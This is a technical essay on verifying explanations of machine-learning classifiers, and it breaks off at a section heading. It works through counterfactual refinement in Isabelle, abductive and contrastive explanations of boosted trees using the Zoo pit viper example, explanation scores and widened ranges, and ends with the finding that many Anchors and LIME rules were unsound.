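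In the credit example, Bob earns 35K, lives in the London postal district N3, and is refused credit. In the counterfactual, he gets a promotion that raises his salary to 40K, then applies and is approved. The first pre-condition is therefore "salary at least 40K". Step 3 fails because Alice, who earns 40K but lives in SE1, is also refused. In her counterfactual, she moves to N3 and gets the credit. The pre-condition becomes "salary at least 40K and living in N3", and the proof succeeds.

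The example departs from the definition in its choice of closest state. Bob's refusal and his approval branch from the initial state, in which he still earns 35K, but Kammüller gives the state after the promotion as the closest one and takes the condition from there. This is sensible, since the initial state leads to both outcomes and nothing true there can explain the difference between them. But somebody then has to compare the two branches and decide which difference matters.

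The figure of 40K also comes from only two salaries. The classifier might approve Bob at 36K, in which case the condition is stronger than necessary. The run does not show whether a higher salary would be enough in SE1. Kammüller leaves out a further round on other districts, but reports that it would show that applicants need higher salaries in areas where mostly Black people live. Kammüller built this bias into the invented data to demonstrate that a rule can expose it.

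### Bob, Alice and school attendance

The classifier in the 2023 example predicts whether a pupil will be present at school or absent. Its inputs are the pupil's area (coastal, non-coastal or London), gender, phase of education, season, transport and ethnicity, and a set of up to four disadvantages, such as special educational needs or being in social care.

Bob has one disadvantage, lives in a non-coastal area and gets the prediction "absent". In the counterfactual, the action "delete" removes his disadvantage and the prediction becomes "present". The first pre-condition is printed as "exactly one disadvantage and non-coastal", which describes Bob when he got the unwelcome prediction. One would expect "no disadvantages and non-coastal", which describes him in the counterfactual.

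Alice has two disadvantages, lives on the coast and also gets "absent". Kammüller and Satija consider two counterfactuals for her. In one, she reduces her disadvantages to one, and they derive the condition "at most one disadvantage and non-coastal", although they do not mention her leaving the coast. In the other, she keeps both disadvantages and moves to London. They add each condition to the pre-condition with "or" and report that the proof in step 3 then succeeds. The final rule has three parts:

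(no disadvantages and coastal) or (at most one disadvantage and non-coastal) or (at most two disadvantages and London)

The 2022 version of the cycle joined conditions only with "and". To justify "or", Kammüller and Satija proved in Isabelle that if three pre-conditions each guarantee a result, then so does the condition that at least one of them is true. The theorem is correct, but it applies only if each pre-condition is sound on its own. In the credit example, Alice satisfied the proposed pre-condition and was refused, so she was a counterexample. But here she has too many disadvantages and lives in the wrong area to satisfy the first pre-condition, so her "absent" result can't refute it.

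The table compares the cases in the run with the final rule.

| Pupil | Disadvantages | Area | Prediction | Satisfies the final rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | non-coastal | absent | yes |
| Bob, after "delete" | 0 | non-coastal | present | yes |
| Alice | 2 | coastal | absent | no |
| Alice, after reducing to one | 1 | not clear | present | only if non-coastal |
| Alice, after moving | 2 | London | present | yes |

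If the final rule is about the classifier's predictions, then Bob, whose case the cycle was meant to explain, is a counterexample to it. The run also provides no support for the part about the coast, since it includes no pupil who lives on the coast and has no disadvantages.

Changing the middle part to "no disadvantages and non-coastal" would fit both of Bob's predictions, but it might not be enough. If Alice got "present" with one disadvantage in a non-coastal area, the classifier treated her differently from Bob even though they matched on both features in the rule. Another feature, such as transport, would then have to explain the difference, and no rule about disadvantages and area alone could be right about both pupils. The simpler possibility is an error in the printed example.

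### Reaching an outcome and receiving it now

The proof can succeed despite Bob because the formula in step 3 contains EF. The formula requires only that a pupil who satisfies the pre-condition can reach a state with the prediction "present", possibly after their data have changed. Bob's disadvantage can be deleted before a new request, so the formula is true of him even though the classifier currently predicts that he will be absent.

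The formula is also true of Alice at the start of the run, when she has two disadvantages and lives on the coast. Both of her counterfactuals lead to "present", but the final rule excludes her. If every pupil could delete disadvantages or move to London as she can, the formula would be true without any pre-condition, and the cycle could stop before revealing anything about the classifier.

The same problem affects the credit example. Alice can move from SE1 to N3 and get her credit, so "salary at least 40K" already satisfies the reachability formula for her. Kammüller nevertheless treats her refusal as a failure of the proof. The cycle uses two different tests. A person who satisfies the pre-condition but lacks the desired outcome may refute a rule about decisions, but only a person who satisfies the pre-condition and can no longer reach the outcome would refute the reachability formula.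 The search for people without the outcome is also too broad as a test of decisions, because even a perfect rule could fail when someone's request is still waiting for an evaluation.

The cycle does have to refer to the future in some way, because a decision appears only after someone has filed a request and the institute has evaluated it. Step 3 could allow only these two actions and keep everyone's data fixed. Bob would then be a counterexample to the middle part of the attendance rule. A simpler repair is to leave out time and require only that the rule be sound, a condition that doesn't involve people or actions.

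Reachability still matters because a refused applicant may care less about the exact rule than about whether any feasible actions lead to approval. A model with explicit actions is well suited to answering that question, but the answer is only as good as the list of actions. The list could include changes that are impossible, such as a pupil removing their special educational needs, or unlikely, such as a family moving to London to improve an attendance prediction.

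### When the rule would equal the black box

Kammüller and Satija write that if the cycle explores all the states and identifies all possible pre-conditions, the resulting rule is equivalent to the black box. The rule would then be the weakest pre-condition of the desired class.

Even with the repair above, the cycle's stopping test does not ensure that the pre-condition is equivalent to the desired class. Step 3 checks only that everyone who satisfies the pre-condition gets that class, so a pre-condition that covers a single approved person can pass. Equivalence also requires that everyone who fails the pre-condition gets the other class. To check this, somebody would have to continue after step 3 succeeds and search for approvals that the pre-condition leaves out.

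That search ends only if the number of inputs is finite, as it is in the attendance example. Three areas and 16 possible sets of disadvantages give 48 combinations. With two genders, two phases of education, four seasons and, say, five means of transport and five ethnic groups, there are 19,200 inputs, which take about 19 seconds to check at a thousand queries a second. In the credit example, a salary can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many inputs unless someone sets a maximum.

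Exploring states takes much more work than exploring inputs, because each state contains the data of everybody in the model. If one pupil's data has 19,200 possible combinations, two pupils' data has about 369 million, although the classifier uses only one pupil's data at a time. The published examples avoid this problem by modelling only Alice, Bob and one institution each, so a proof about "every person" covers two people and whatever data their actions can give them.

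After an exhaustive search, the table of answers determines the classifier, so the rule is useful as a shorter way of writing the table. Isabelle can prove that the rule agrees with the table, but not that the table agrees with the real classifier, because that depends on the queries someone made and entered.

### What the cycle leaves to people

Kammüller and Satija describe their work as a proof of concept. Their example is synthetic, though based on real data points that they modified to protect privacy. They assume that people find logical rules transparent and note that only user studies could confirm this. A reviewer objected that the paper relied on one constructed example and made no comparison with leading explanation methods. In the published reply, Kammüller and Satija agreed that the method needs a user study and tests on more datasets.

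They also leave open how far a computer could find the additional conditions by itself. The definition of a counterfactual produces a set of candidates, and a person has to choose one and work out what distinguishes it from the refusal. The cycle adapts an older procedure for improving the design of secure systems, which has the same difficulty. *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* calls finding a refinement "a creative and ambiguous process" that reflects the programmer's skill.

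No later paper seems to have developed the cycle further. Middlesex University's publication list *Kammueller, Dr Florian* extends to October 2026 but has no title about the cycle after 2023. Kammüller has since used the framework mainly for security. For example, *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (2025) applies it to groups of satellites that train a model together. The most recent title on the list concerns generative AI for "refining refinements" in the framework. If language models can propose refinements of a system's design, they might also propose the conditions that the cycle needs, much as they propose pre-conditions in King and colleagues' work.

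### Synthesizing a program from probed outputs

Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues automated the proposal step in an earlier method, RICE, described in *Why did you do that?* (2019). RICE uses inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for a logical program that reproduces a set of examples. Kammüller and Satija consider this similar to their own cycle, which also generalizes from negative examples.

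Paçacı and colleagues tested RICE on a small neural network that decides whether a car should stop or go at a traffic light. The inputs are the three lights and the car's distance from them, up to 100 metres. The researchers generated 50,000 examples from simple rules and gave 2% of them random errors. Under these rules, the car should stop at a red light if it is less than 60 metres away and at an amber light if it is between 10 and 80 metres away, and it should always go at a green light. The trained network was 99% accurate.

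RICE first probes the network by changing one input at a time. For each light, it tries every distance in steps of one metre, which takes 303 queries in total. It keeps only the points on either side of a change in the output and the two ends of the range, which leaves twelve examples. These examples already show that the network had learned the limit for red exactly, but at amber it stopped the car at distances of 9 to 78 metres instead of 10 to 80.

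The program that searches for an explanation could not handle all the inputs at once, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only the four examples for the red light. The first program it found was correct. It stops the car if the distance is below 60 metres and otherwise lets it go. Their printed English translation reverses the actions, so the car goes when it is close to a red light and stops when it is farther away. The version in logical clauses contains the same reversal and also tests the red light where it should test the distance. A single query at 30 metres would have exposed the mistake.

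RICE also failed to find a program for networks with accuracy below 90%. This may be because a less accurate network changes its output in more places, all of which the program has to reproduce. That would be a serious limitation, since people may need explanations most for models that make many mistakes. However, probing works just as well for irregular inputs, such as red and green lights on at the same time, and can reveal what the network does in situations missing from its training data.

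RICE does not search for counterexamples after the program is finished. Paçacı and colleagues suggest adding such a search by comparing the program with the network on random inputs. Suppose the network lets the car go at a red light in a 30-centimetre stretch between two probed distances. The probing would miss this, but a thousand random distances would have about a 95% chance of including at least one in that stretch. The mismatch could then become a new example for the next program, if the program search can handle it.

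## Proving a rule from the model's own formula

Anyone with a model's parameters can write the model as a formula and have a solver search all of its inputs at once, instead of choosing which inputs to try. If the network at the traffic light lets the car go in a 30-centimetre stretch that probing has missed, the solver will return a point in that stretch as a counterexample. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the rule is sound over the whole feature space. The proof is about the formula, so it holds for the model in use only if the formula matches that model.

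Suppose a classifier f gives the input v the class c. A set X of features is sufficient for this decision if

for every input x: if x has the same values as v on all features in X, then f(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. The name comes from abduction, reasoning back from an observation to facts that would account for it. The lender's approval of the applicant with an income, no debt and a guarantor has two abductive explanations, one being the income together with the lack of debt and the other the guarantor alone.

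Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced these explanations to machine learning in 2018, calling them prime implicant explanations. An implicant of a formula is a set of literals that together make the formula true, and it is prime if removing any literal would break that guarantee. Their method translated a Bayesian network classifier, which computes probabilities from a diagram of how features depend on one another, into a logical form that represents all the classifier's prime implicants. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) objected that this form can become exponentially large and that the method works only for Bayesian networks. They proposed computing explanations one at a time, for any model that can be written as constraints for a solver.

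### Writing trees as constraints

A year later, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree adds a number to one class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Their example, which is small enough to work through by hand, sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree tests a single condition. The data describe each animal by 17 features, including its name, but the trees use only seven.

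| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Score for the pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
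| reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

The pit viper is a venomous snake with a tail and a backbone but none of the other four features. Its only positive score is for "reptile", so the model predicts that class.

Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends becomes a constraint. If r₁ is the output of the first tree, its two constraints are

tail → r₁ = −0.0547

no tail → r₁ = 0.0079

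A deeper tree needs more conditions on the left of the arrow. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives a tree with the path "age at least 30 and income below 50k → output 1". If a class has several trees, another constraint adds up their outputs. A feature with several categories becomes one yes-or-no variable per category, and exactly one of them must be true.

Real models produce much longer formulas. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, used models with 50 trees per class, each at most three or four questions deep. The formula for the largest model had 10,183 variables and 102,611 elementary constraints.

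To test whether some of the pit viper's features are sufficient for "reptile", one gives the solver the values of those features, the constraints for all seven trees, and the requirement that some other class score at least as high as "reptile".

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find an abductive explanation works like Cooper and Amgoud's method for a table of past decisions, but with a solver in place of the table. The algorithm removes the input's feature values one at a time and uses the solver to check whether another class is now possible. If so, it puts the value back, and if not, it leaves the value out. One pass is enough because removing values only adds inputs for the rule to cover, so a counterexample found at one step still holds after later removals. An input with n features therefore takes n calls to the solver, although a single call can be slow for a complicated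 model.

Ignatiev and colleagues first apply the algorithm to a bear. The ten features that the trees don't use can go at once. The next candidate is "no feathers". Without it, the score for "bird" could rise to 0.2853, but "mammal" has 0.3615 because the bear gives milk, so "no feathers" can go too. When the algorithm then removes "milk", the solver finds a feathered animal without milk, which the model classifies as a bird. "Milk" has to stay. No other class can score more than 0.2853, so everything else can go, and the explanation is "milk, so mammal". (The paper lists the bear as venomous in one place and as harmless in another, but this makes no difference to the result.)

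This rule covers 64 of the 128 possible combinations of answers to the seven questions. These include every combination the model classifies as "mammal", because an animal without milk scores −0.0537 for "mammal" and at least −0.0445 for "reptile". "Milk" is therefore the weakest pre-condition of "mammal", and this single literal fully describes when the model predicts that class.

The pit viper needs a longer rule. The table shows how the algorithm runs if it takes the seven features in the order the paper lists for the bear.

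| Value removed | Best rival the solver can find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no feathers | bird, 0.2853 | keep |
| no milk | mammal, 0.3615 | keep |
| backbone | invertebrate, 0.1088 | keep |
| venomous | none | drop |
| no fins | fish, 0.1946 | keep |
| not six-legged | bug, 0.1842 | keep |
| tail | amphibian, 0.0079 | keep |

"Venomous" can be dropped from the rule because a non-venomous snake with a tail still scores −0.0445 for "reptile", slightly more than its −0.0537 for "mammal". Once "venomous" is dropped, "tail" must be kept, because the model would classify an animal with neither a tail nor venom as an amphibian. The resulting rule is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six-legged and tail, so reptile", which has six literals. Anchors finds a rule with only four literals for the same snake, but a toad is a counterexample to it.

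The proved rule doesn't mention venom, although venom is the only feature that the reptile tree tests. The tail only rules out "amphibian", but someone who took the rule as an account of how the model works would conclude that the model recognizes reptiles partly by their tails.

If the algorithm tests "tail" before "venomous", it drops "tail" and keeps "venomous" instead, because a venomous animal scores 0.0290 for "reptile" and at most 0.0079 for "amphibian". The decision has no other abductive explanations, because changing any one of the other five features changes the class. The model classifies only three of the 128 feature combinations as reptiles, and each of the two rules covers two of them. Joining the two rules with "or" gives the weakest pre-condition of "reptile".

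### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation names features whose change could alter the decision. Formally, it is a set Y of features for which

there is an input x that has the same values as v on all features outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c

Again, no smaller set inside Y may have the same property. The pit viper has six contrastive explanations.

| Features changed | New class |
|---|---|
| feathers | bird |
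| milk | mammal |
| backbone | invertebrate |
| fins | fish |
| six legs | bug |
| tail and venomous | amphibian |

Neither the tail nor the venom is enough alone, because a venomous snake without a tail is still a reptile, and so is a non-venomous one with a tail.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set for the contrastive explanations, and every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set for the abductive ones. To see why, suppose a set X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then fixing X leaves every feature in Y free to change, which can alter the class, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some counterexample agrees with the input on X. The features on which the counterexample differs from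 the input include a contrastive explanation, which therefore shares no feature with X.

For the pit viper, a minimal hitting set contains all five features that can each change the class alone, plus either "tail" or "venomous", which gives the two abductive explanations. In the other direction, each of the five shared features hits both abductive explanations by itself, and the only other minimal hitting set is "tail" and "venomous" together. A program can therefore compute all explanations of one kind from a full list of the other kind.

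A contrastive explanation is weaker than an abductive one, since it guarantees only that at least one change to the named features alters the class. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues add the conditions under which the change is certain to work. Their example is the lender's formula. The lender rejects the applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor, and the contrastive explanations are "debt" and "guarantor". Clearing the debt leads to approval if the applicant keeps the income, with or without a guarantor. Finding a guarantor leads to approval regardless of income and debt. Similarly, the Zoo model would certainly classify a pit viper with feathers as a bird as long as the animal gave no milk.

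To compute this, the program finds a contrastive explanation together with an altered input that gets the new class. It then looks for an abductive explanation of the altered input that includes all the changed features. Any other features in that explanation must stay as they are. In tests on 3,755 predictions by boosted trees, using 21 datasets, on average two features had to change, eight had to stay fixed, and the computation took 2.1 seconds. The obvious alternative, listing every altered input that changes as few features as possible, did not finish within five minutes for 428 of the predictions, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries.

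### One decision, several explanations

An abductive explanation is a true statement about the model, but it may be only one of many. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a lender that approves a loan if at least one of these is true:

- the applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education
- the applicant's credit score is above 700
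- the applicant's bank balance is above 50,000

An applicant aged 30 asks for an education loan, with a credit score of 750 and a bank balance of 60,000. The approval has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, the credit score alone, and the bank balance alone. If the lender reports only age and purpose, the applicant cannot tell whether the credit score mattered or whether it would have been enough by itself.

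The explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tests features for deletion. If it tests the credit score first, then the balance, the age and the purpose, it can drop the credit score because the balance is sufficient, and then the balance because the age and purpose are sufficient. It must keep those two. If it starts with the age and the purpose instead, it drops both and ends with a single feature. Deletion guarantees that an explanation contains no superfluous features, but not that it is the shortest one.

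The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues also has an algorithm for the shortest explanation, which builds on hitting sets. It collects counterexamples and always proposes the smallest set of features that would exclude all of those found so far. In the loan example, it might go as follows:

1. It first proposes the empty set. The solver returns a rejected applicant who fails on all four features, so the explanation must contain at least one of them.
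2. It proposes the age. The solver returns a rejected 30-year-old who wants a car and has a poor credit score and little money. The explanation must therefore contain the purpose, the credit score or the balance.
3. It proposes the purpose. The solver returns an 18-year-old student with a poor credit score and little money. The explanation must also contain the age, the credit score or the balance.
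4. It proposes the credit score, which excludes all three counterexamples. The solver finds no other, so this is a shortest explanation.

In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. The bank balance would also have been a shortest explanation, so asking for the shortest does not single out one explanation either.

A single decision can have thousands of explanations. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least eight of 15 conditions, and an applicant meets all 15. Any eight of the conditions are sufficient for approval and no seven are, so this approval has 6,435 abductive explanations. The full list is too long to be practical to read, and any single explanation leaves out seven conditions that mattered just as much as the eight it includes.

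### Scores built from explanations

Biradar and colleagues propose three scores that each summarize all the abductive explanations of a decision in one number per feature. Two come from the theory of voting power. The Holler–Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature, and the Deegan–Packel index adds up 1/k for each of them, where k is the number of features in the explanation. The third, the responsibility index, is 1/k for the shortest explanation that contains the feature. Another group independently arrived at the first two scores at the same time and called them formal feature attribution.

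Létoffé and colleagues prefer to keep the Shapley value, the averaging method behind SHAP, but change what it averages. Their version records only whether the fixed features are sufficient for the decision, instead of changes in the model's expected output. In any order of fixing the features, one feature completes a sufficient set, and a feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so. For the pit viper, the tail completes the set only if the five shared features come first, in any order, and the venom comes last, which is true of 1 in 42 orders.

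The table gives all four scores for the pit viper and for Biradar and colleagues' loan applicant.

| Feature | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility | Shapley value for sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pit viper: each of the five shared features | 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/21 |
| pit viper: tail, venomous | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/42 |
| loan: credit score, bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| loan: age, purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

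The scores rate the importance of features differently. Holler–Packel gives all the loan features equal importance, although the credit score is sufficient and the age is not. Responsibility gives equal importance to all seven of the pit viper's features, although five are indispensable and the other two can replace each other. Biradar and colleagues proved that each of their scores is the only one that meets a particular set of requirements, but this doesn't settle which requirements a user should want.

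All four give zero to a feature that appears in no abductive explanation. Ordinary SHAP scores can give such a feature a nonzero value, as they did for Létoffé and colleagues' model with three features. The sufficiency score gives 1 to that model's decisive feature and 0 to the two irrelevant ones.

All these scores take substantial computing time. The three indices require the explanations themselves, and there may be thousands. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, instead estimates the Shapley value from random orderings of the features, but each step still has to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For complex models, nuSHAP checks this only against a sample of inputs, so its scores lack the guarantee that a solver would provide. In tests on 11 datasets, its rankings of the most important features often had little in common with SHAP's, with average agreement between 0 and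 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. This confirms that the two tools measure different things, but the tests did not measure which ranking helps people more.

A list of scores also doesn't show which features are enough to guarantee the decision. The loan scores alone don't show that age and purpose are sufficient together, or that the credit score is sufficient without the balance. Someone who has to rely on the explanation would need at least one proved rule alongside the scores.

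### From exact values to ranges

The abductive explanations described so far fix each feature at its value in the input. This matters little for yes-or-no features, but a rule that begins "income = 41,250" applies to hardly anyone else. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues replace each exact value with a set of values as large as possible without making the rule unsound.

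In one of their examples, a student's final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional research project and a weighted average of the other marks:

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework

All marks run from 0 to 10, and a final score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student scores 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. One abductive explanation is "quiz = 5 and project = 8, so B". It is sound because even with full marks for the exam and the homework, the average is 8.5. The widened rule is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8, so B". If all marks were whole numbers, the original rule would cover 1 of the 121 combinations of quiz and project marks, and the widened rule would cover 14.

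For a categorical feature, the program tries adding the other values one at a time and keeps those that leave the rule sound. Another example is a model that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. The rule "junior and red, so risk" becomes "junior or senior, and red, blue, green or black, so risk". The new rule covers 8 of the 18 possible combinations instead of 1, and the model predicts no risk for the other ten. In the Zoo model, the same method would turn the pit viper's "legs = 0" into "any number of legs except six".

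For numbers, the program moves each limit outwards in small steps and uses the solver to check after each step whether the rule is still sound. In the grade example, the exact upper limits are just below 6.67 for the quiz and just below 9 for the project, so the program stopped slightly short. Smaller steps would get closer but need more calls to the solver.

To avoid the steps, Rocha Filho and colleagues use the solver to find the smallest value above a feature's current one at which the class can change, and set the feature's upper limit just below it. If the class can't change, the limit is the highest value the feature can take. Their simpler method, Onestep, does this for each feature in turn.

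Each range restricts those widened after it. In one example, a model classifies an iris as setosa. Its sepal width is 3.4 cm, its petal length 1.4 cm and its petal width 0.3 cm. Onestep widens the sepal width range first, down to 2.51 cm. After that, neither petal measurement can increase. The more thorough method, Twostep, first widens every range part of the way, by a quarter, a half or three quarters of what Onestep would allow, and then goes through the features again to widen each range fully.

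| Feature | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered, out of 150 | 8 | 13 |

The largest average gain in coverage, 72.6%, amounts to only about one more sample per rule. For a neural network that classifies 214 samples of glass, the average rule went from covering 1.46 samples to covering 2.52. The gain is measured against Onestep. Rocha Filho and colleagues did not run the step-by-step method of Izza and colleagues, but argue that Onestep already improves on it.

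Coverage depended heavily on the number of features. For a linear model of blood donors with four features, the average rule covered about 520 of 748 people with either method. For neural networks on the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, the average rule covered between 1.00 and 1.07 inputs, so nearly every rule applied only to the input it was meant to explain. On the dataset with 34 features, Twostep took up to two and a half times as long as Onestep and covered no more inputs. Rocha Filho and colleagues acknowledge this loss of coverage and point out that both methods start from a single abductive explanation, so they can miss another that uses fewer features and covers more inputs.

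### A guaranteed class with uncertain confidence

Many classifiers also output how confident they are, but an abductive explanation guarantees nothing about this number. For example, the pit viper's score for "reptile" is 0.0827 above that of the second-highest class. Two rules explain this prediction, and both are sound and equally long. Among the animals covered by the rule with "tail", the lead can shrink to 0.0092, while under the rule with "venomous" it never falls below 0.0211.

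Chagas and colleagues studied this for boosted trees with two classes. Such a model adds up the outputs of its trees to a score S, predicts one class if S is at least 0 and the other if it is negative, and converts the score into a probability for the first class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

In a small example with two trees, "petal width = 1.9, so setosa" is a sound rule. A flower that satisfies it scores −5 or −3, depending on its petal length. The model is therefore 99.3% or 95.3% confident that the flower is a setosa, and the rule guarantees only 95.3% confidence.

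Chagas and colleagues find a rule's guaranteed confidence by having the solver look for the covered input whose score is closest to 0. They then change the deletion algorithm so that it drops a feature only if this worst score stays beyond a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 0, the result is an ordinary abductive explanation. The threshold can't be stricter than the score of the input being explained, since that input always satisfies its own rule.

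The tests covered four datasets, with 100 inputs from each class. For one class of emails in the Spambase dataset, the model's average confidence was 92%, but the ordinary explanations guaranteed only 52% on average. Requiring the worst score to be at least three quarters of the input's own score raised the guarantee to 89%, but the explanations grew from about 13 to 19 of the 57 features. The gap was smaller for one class of mushrooms, where the average confidence was 99% and ordinary explanations already guaranteed 83%.

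More confidence doesn't always require a longer rule. For 1% to 34% of the inputs, depending on the dataset and the class, the researchers found an explanation of the same length that guaranteed higher confidence. Adding features to an existing explanation isn't always enough, either. For one person in a dataset about income, an explanation with five features guaranteed a confidence of 51%, and one with six guaranteed 89%. The longer explanation drops age and occupation and adds three other features. These confidence levels are the model's own estimates, so a guarantee of 89% does not mean that the model is right about 89% of such people.

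## Testing and repairing a rule found by sampling

Anchors finds a rule by sampling but cannot prove it, while a solver can prove a rule if it has the model's formula. Ignatiev and colleagues combined the two approaches in their 2019 paper on boosted trees. Their tool, XPlainer, checks whether a rule produced by sampling is sound. It repairs the rule if it is unsound and removes any unnecessary literals if it is sound.

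Validating a rule takes one solver call, which returns a counterexample if there is one. For the pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so reptile". One counterexample is the toad, which satisfies all four literals but has neither a tail nor venom, so it scores 0.0079 for "amphibian" and −0.0445 for "reptile". The toad is in the dataset, so a search through the data would have found it too. Any ordinary bird is also a counterexample, because feathers give "bird" a score of 0.2853.

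One counterexample may not show what is wrong with a rule, so the solver can exclude each one it finds and search for another until it has listed as many as the user wants.

### Repairing and refining

To repair a rule, XPlainer runs the deletion algorithm from the previous section, starting with all the input's feature values. It first tries to drop the values that are not in the old rule, then the old rule's own literals. By then few other values are left to guarantee the class, so the old literals are more likely to be needed.

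For the pit viper, the algorithm has to keep four values from outside the Anchors rule: "no feathers", "backbone", "not six-legged" and "tail". It can drop "venomous" and every value the model doesn't use. From the Anchors rule itself, it keeps "no milk" and "no fins" but drops "no hair" and "no teeth". The model doesn't use hair or teeth, so it doesn't matter that the paper prints "toothed" in one place. The result is the six-literal rule from the previous section.

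The repaired rule can still be very different from the original. Take the lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and wants an education loan, or has a good credit score, or has a large bank balance. Suppose a sampling method explains the approval of an applicant who meets all these conditions with "over 20, so approve". If the algorithm tests the purpose first, then the credit score and then the balance, it drops the purpose and credit score but keeps the balance. It can then drop the age too, which leaves "large balance, so approve", a rule that shares no condition with the original. If it tested the purpose last, it would produce "over 20 and education, so approve". Ignatiev and colleagues accept this weakness because their repair needs at most one solver call per feature, and finding the closest sound rule is probably much harder.

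Refining a sound rule is easier. The deletion algorithm starts from the rule's literals instead of the whole input, so a rule with three literals needs only three calls. For the lender with eight possible applicants, "income and no debt and guarantor, so approve" is sound but covers only one applicant. If the algorithm tests the literals in that order, it drops the first two and leaves "guarantor, so approve", which covers four.

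### Three combinations out of 32

The Zoo model uses seven features, and the Anchors rule for the pit viper fixes only two of them, milk and fins. The other five can take 32 combinations of values. The model predicts "bird" for 16 of these, "bug" for eight, "invertebrate" for four, "reptile" for three and "amphibian" for one. If all combinations count equally, the rule's precision is 3/32, or about 9%. The table shows how precision rises as the missing literals are added.

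| Pre-condition of "reptile" | Combinations satisfying it | Reptiles among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no milk, no fins | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| and no feathers | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| and not six-legged | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| and backbone | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| and tail | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Anchors could report a much higher figure for the same rule because it tests real rows with the rule's features overwritten, instead of trying all combinations equally often. Eight of the 32 combinations have both feathers and six legs, which no animal in the real rows has. Overwriting also creates examples that support the rule. A wolf has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, so the model classifies it as a reptile once the sampler replaces "milk" with "no milk". The model also classifies a trout as a reptile once the sampler replaces "fins" with "no fins".

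If 60 of every 100 animals in the data have a backbone and a tail but no feathers, the sampler would estimate the rule's precision at about 60%. That is far above 9% but well below the usual threshold of 95%, because every bird is a counterexample to the rule. The sampler's distribution may therefore not fully explain why Anchors returned the rule.

### The 2019 comparison

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested how often this happens on five real datasets, which cover incomes, Lending Club loans, prisoners released in North Carolina, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and German borrowers. For each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model on 80% of the data, with 50 trees per class, each three questions deep. They then explained the model's decision for every distinct input, 15,467 in all, and validated each explanation.

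The researchers also tested LIME, an earlier tool by the inventors of Anchors. LIME fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs near one input, and its most heavily weighted features can serve as the literals of a rule. The user has to set how many features LIME selects. The researchers set this number to the length of a rule they had already proved for the same input, information that was not supplied to Anchors.

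| Dataset | Inputs | Unsound (Anchors) | Unsound (LIME) | Literals (Anchors) | Literals after repair or refinement | Literals in shortest sound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| released prisoners | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
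| German borrowers | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Across all inputs, about 64% of the rules from Anchors and 61% of those from LIME were unsound. The opposite fault, a sound rule with superfluous literals, was rare for Anchors, at no more than 1.7% on any dataset, but reached 20.6% for LIME on the COMPAS data.

The average rule lengths suggest that the Lending Club model was an exception because its decisions usually depend on one or two features, so a very short rule can be sound. For the German borrowers, repaired rules have nine literals on average, while the rules from Anchors have about two. Those rules usually passed the precision threshold of Anchors with far fewer literals than they needed to be sound.

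For four of the datasets, validation took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average, less than Anchors had needed to find the rule, and repair took between 0.12 and 0.41 seconds. For the model of German borrowers, validation took 1.3 seconds and repair took 8.3. Finding the shortest sound rule for that model took 63 seconds and saved fewer than three literals. Ignatiev and colleagues expect the method to suit small and medium-sized models, because the solver's task is NP-hard.

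### What Anchors promises

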